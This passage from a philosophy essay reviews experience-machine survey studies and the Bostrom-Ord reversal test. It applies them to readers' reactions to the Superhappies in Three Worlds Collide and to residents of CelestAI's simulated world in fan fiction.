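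Students were more willing to accept the machine when they were choosing for a stranger than for themselves. Readers' unease therefore can't come only from seeing the change from outside, and imagining the loss of their own lives may disturb them more. No version in these studies let people follow someone through a day in the machine, so a view from inside might still reassure them further.

One commenter on *Three Worlds Collide* would rather learn from professional philosophers, who argue explicitly, than from a novelist who decides which dilemmas readers meet and in what order. Another noticed that they agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took this as a sign of manipulation. Suspicion of fiction is reasonable, but philosophers do not seem to be much safer guides. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) found that philosophers answered different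 versions of Nozick's question only slightly more consistently than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had ignored or embellished part of the scenario.

The majority who chose the machine in Weijers's last version may still have valued reality, because the machine life was also far more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said the stranger should choose the real one. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but will give up reality for enough pleasure.

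The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants had no way to answer that the lives were equally good. But they explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A stronger objection is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would still choose the real life, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but not of how much.

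Hindriks and Douven (2018) came closest to testing the Superhappies' offer when they replaced Nozick's machine with a pill. The share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a different question from Nozick's, because someone on the pill still perceives the real world and merely feels better than the situation warrants. That makes the pill a poor test of whether reality matters, but a fairly good test of how people react to losing painful feelings and little else. The pill removed both the false world and the strange equipment, a tank and electrodes, so some of the increase may have come from its familiarity.

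Other people's choices also affect willingness to plug in. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans about a single-user machine with imitations of everyone they liked, and 42% thought it would be best for them to accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, so they could not see the real people again whatever they chose, and 68% accepted. CelestAI benefits from the same effect whenever it uploads somebody's friends. Weijers also found that depressed people and those interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, but he tested many traits, so some of these links may be due to chance.

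In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain people's reluctance to plug into the machine. He adds the example of Second Life, an online world where many users find meaning. The title goes too far, given how Rowland's participants answered. But the original finding that most people refuse the machine is much weaker evidence about what makes a life good than philosophers used to think.

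### Offering pain to people who have none

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether lowering it would also be bad. If she says yes, she must think the present level is about right, which would be a surprising coincidence. Unless she can explain why neither change would be an improvement, she probably favors the present level because it is the present one.

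The test is easy to apply to the Superhappies. Imagine that humans have never felt pain, embarrassment or heartbreak, and that other reflexes keep them safe. A far more powerful species arrives that has all three feelings and believes they make life deeper. It offers to give these feelings to every human child and to adopt some human customs in return.

Almost every reader would want Akon to refuse. A reader who also wants him to refuse the original deal has to explain why humans should keep whatever amount of pain they happen to have.

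A reader who objects to the Superhappies could say that the present amount of pain is best, but few people believe that. Most would take a safe treatment that reduced everybody's pain by a tenth, and hardly anyone would take one that increased it by a tenth. A reader who would take the first treatment already thinks that less pain would be better, so her objection must be to how far the Superhappies would reduce pain or how they would do it.

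A better answer is that redesigning a mind is dangerous in either direction, though less so for aliens as competent as the Superhappies. Bostrom and Ord have a second test, the *double reversal*, that allows for the drawbacks and risks of making a change. Suppose radiation from a nova is about to double all human pain. Doctors give everyone a permanent treatment that halves it, so the two effects cancel and nobody notices any difference. Years later the radiation fades. If the doctors do nothing, everyone will feel half as much pain as before. To keep pain at its old level, they would have to reverse the treatment, making everyone hurt more.

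Most people wouldn't ask for that. Yet some of them would have refused a treatment that halved their pain in ordinary times, and status quo bias is a likely reason. The case is harder if the radiation multiplies pain by 100 and the treatment divides it by 100, because once the radiation fades, people are left with 1% of the pain they used to have. Some might want part of it back so that they could grieve properly for the dead. Their position passes the test, since they would make a change to get the pain they value.

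Another answer doesn't claim that any particular amount of pain is best. A French speaker and a Japanese speaker might both refuse to have their first language replaced with the other's, without believing their own is superior, because each has jokes, songs and friendships in their own language. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to keep the valuable things they already have, even when they could swap them for something somewhat better. If Cohen is right, some of what looks like status quo bias is reasonable loyalty. A widow may want to go on missing her husband because missing him is part of the life they made together, while a widow who feels no pain may have other ways to honour her life with her husband.

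This sort of loyalty gives the widow a reason to keep her own grief, but it is a much weaker reason for giving grief to a child who has not yet lost anyone, and little reason for her to keep her toothache.

The reversed story also helps separate what the Superhappies offer from how they offer it. Readers who would dislike seeing heartbreak forced on painless humans, and who also dislike seeing it taken from ordinary humans, may object to the force in both cases. One reader of *Three Worlds Collide* admitted to minding the life that would result less than the fact that the change was sudden and came from outside. In a later discussion of *Normal Ending*, another complained that people had no choice, and thought it a beginner's mistake for a species devoted to happiness to remove even harmless options. Neither a bias towards the present amount of pain nor disgust at eating infants can explain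 an objection that applies equally to adding pain and removing it. This objection still applies after more changes to the story than any other complaint readers made about the Superhappies.

A similar reversal can be applied to CelestAI's residents. Suppose Lavender, the pony in Chatoyance's story, learns that she can go back to Berlin with a human body and a comfortable income, and refuses. Her refusal is weak evidence for a reader's suspicion that CelestAI has tampered with her mind. Half of De Brigard's students turned down Monaco, and no one had tampered with their minds. Lavender has friends in Equestria and a life she is used to, so she might well refuse to leave even if CelestAI had never edited her. For the same reason, her refusal is equally weak evidence that she was right to come.
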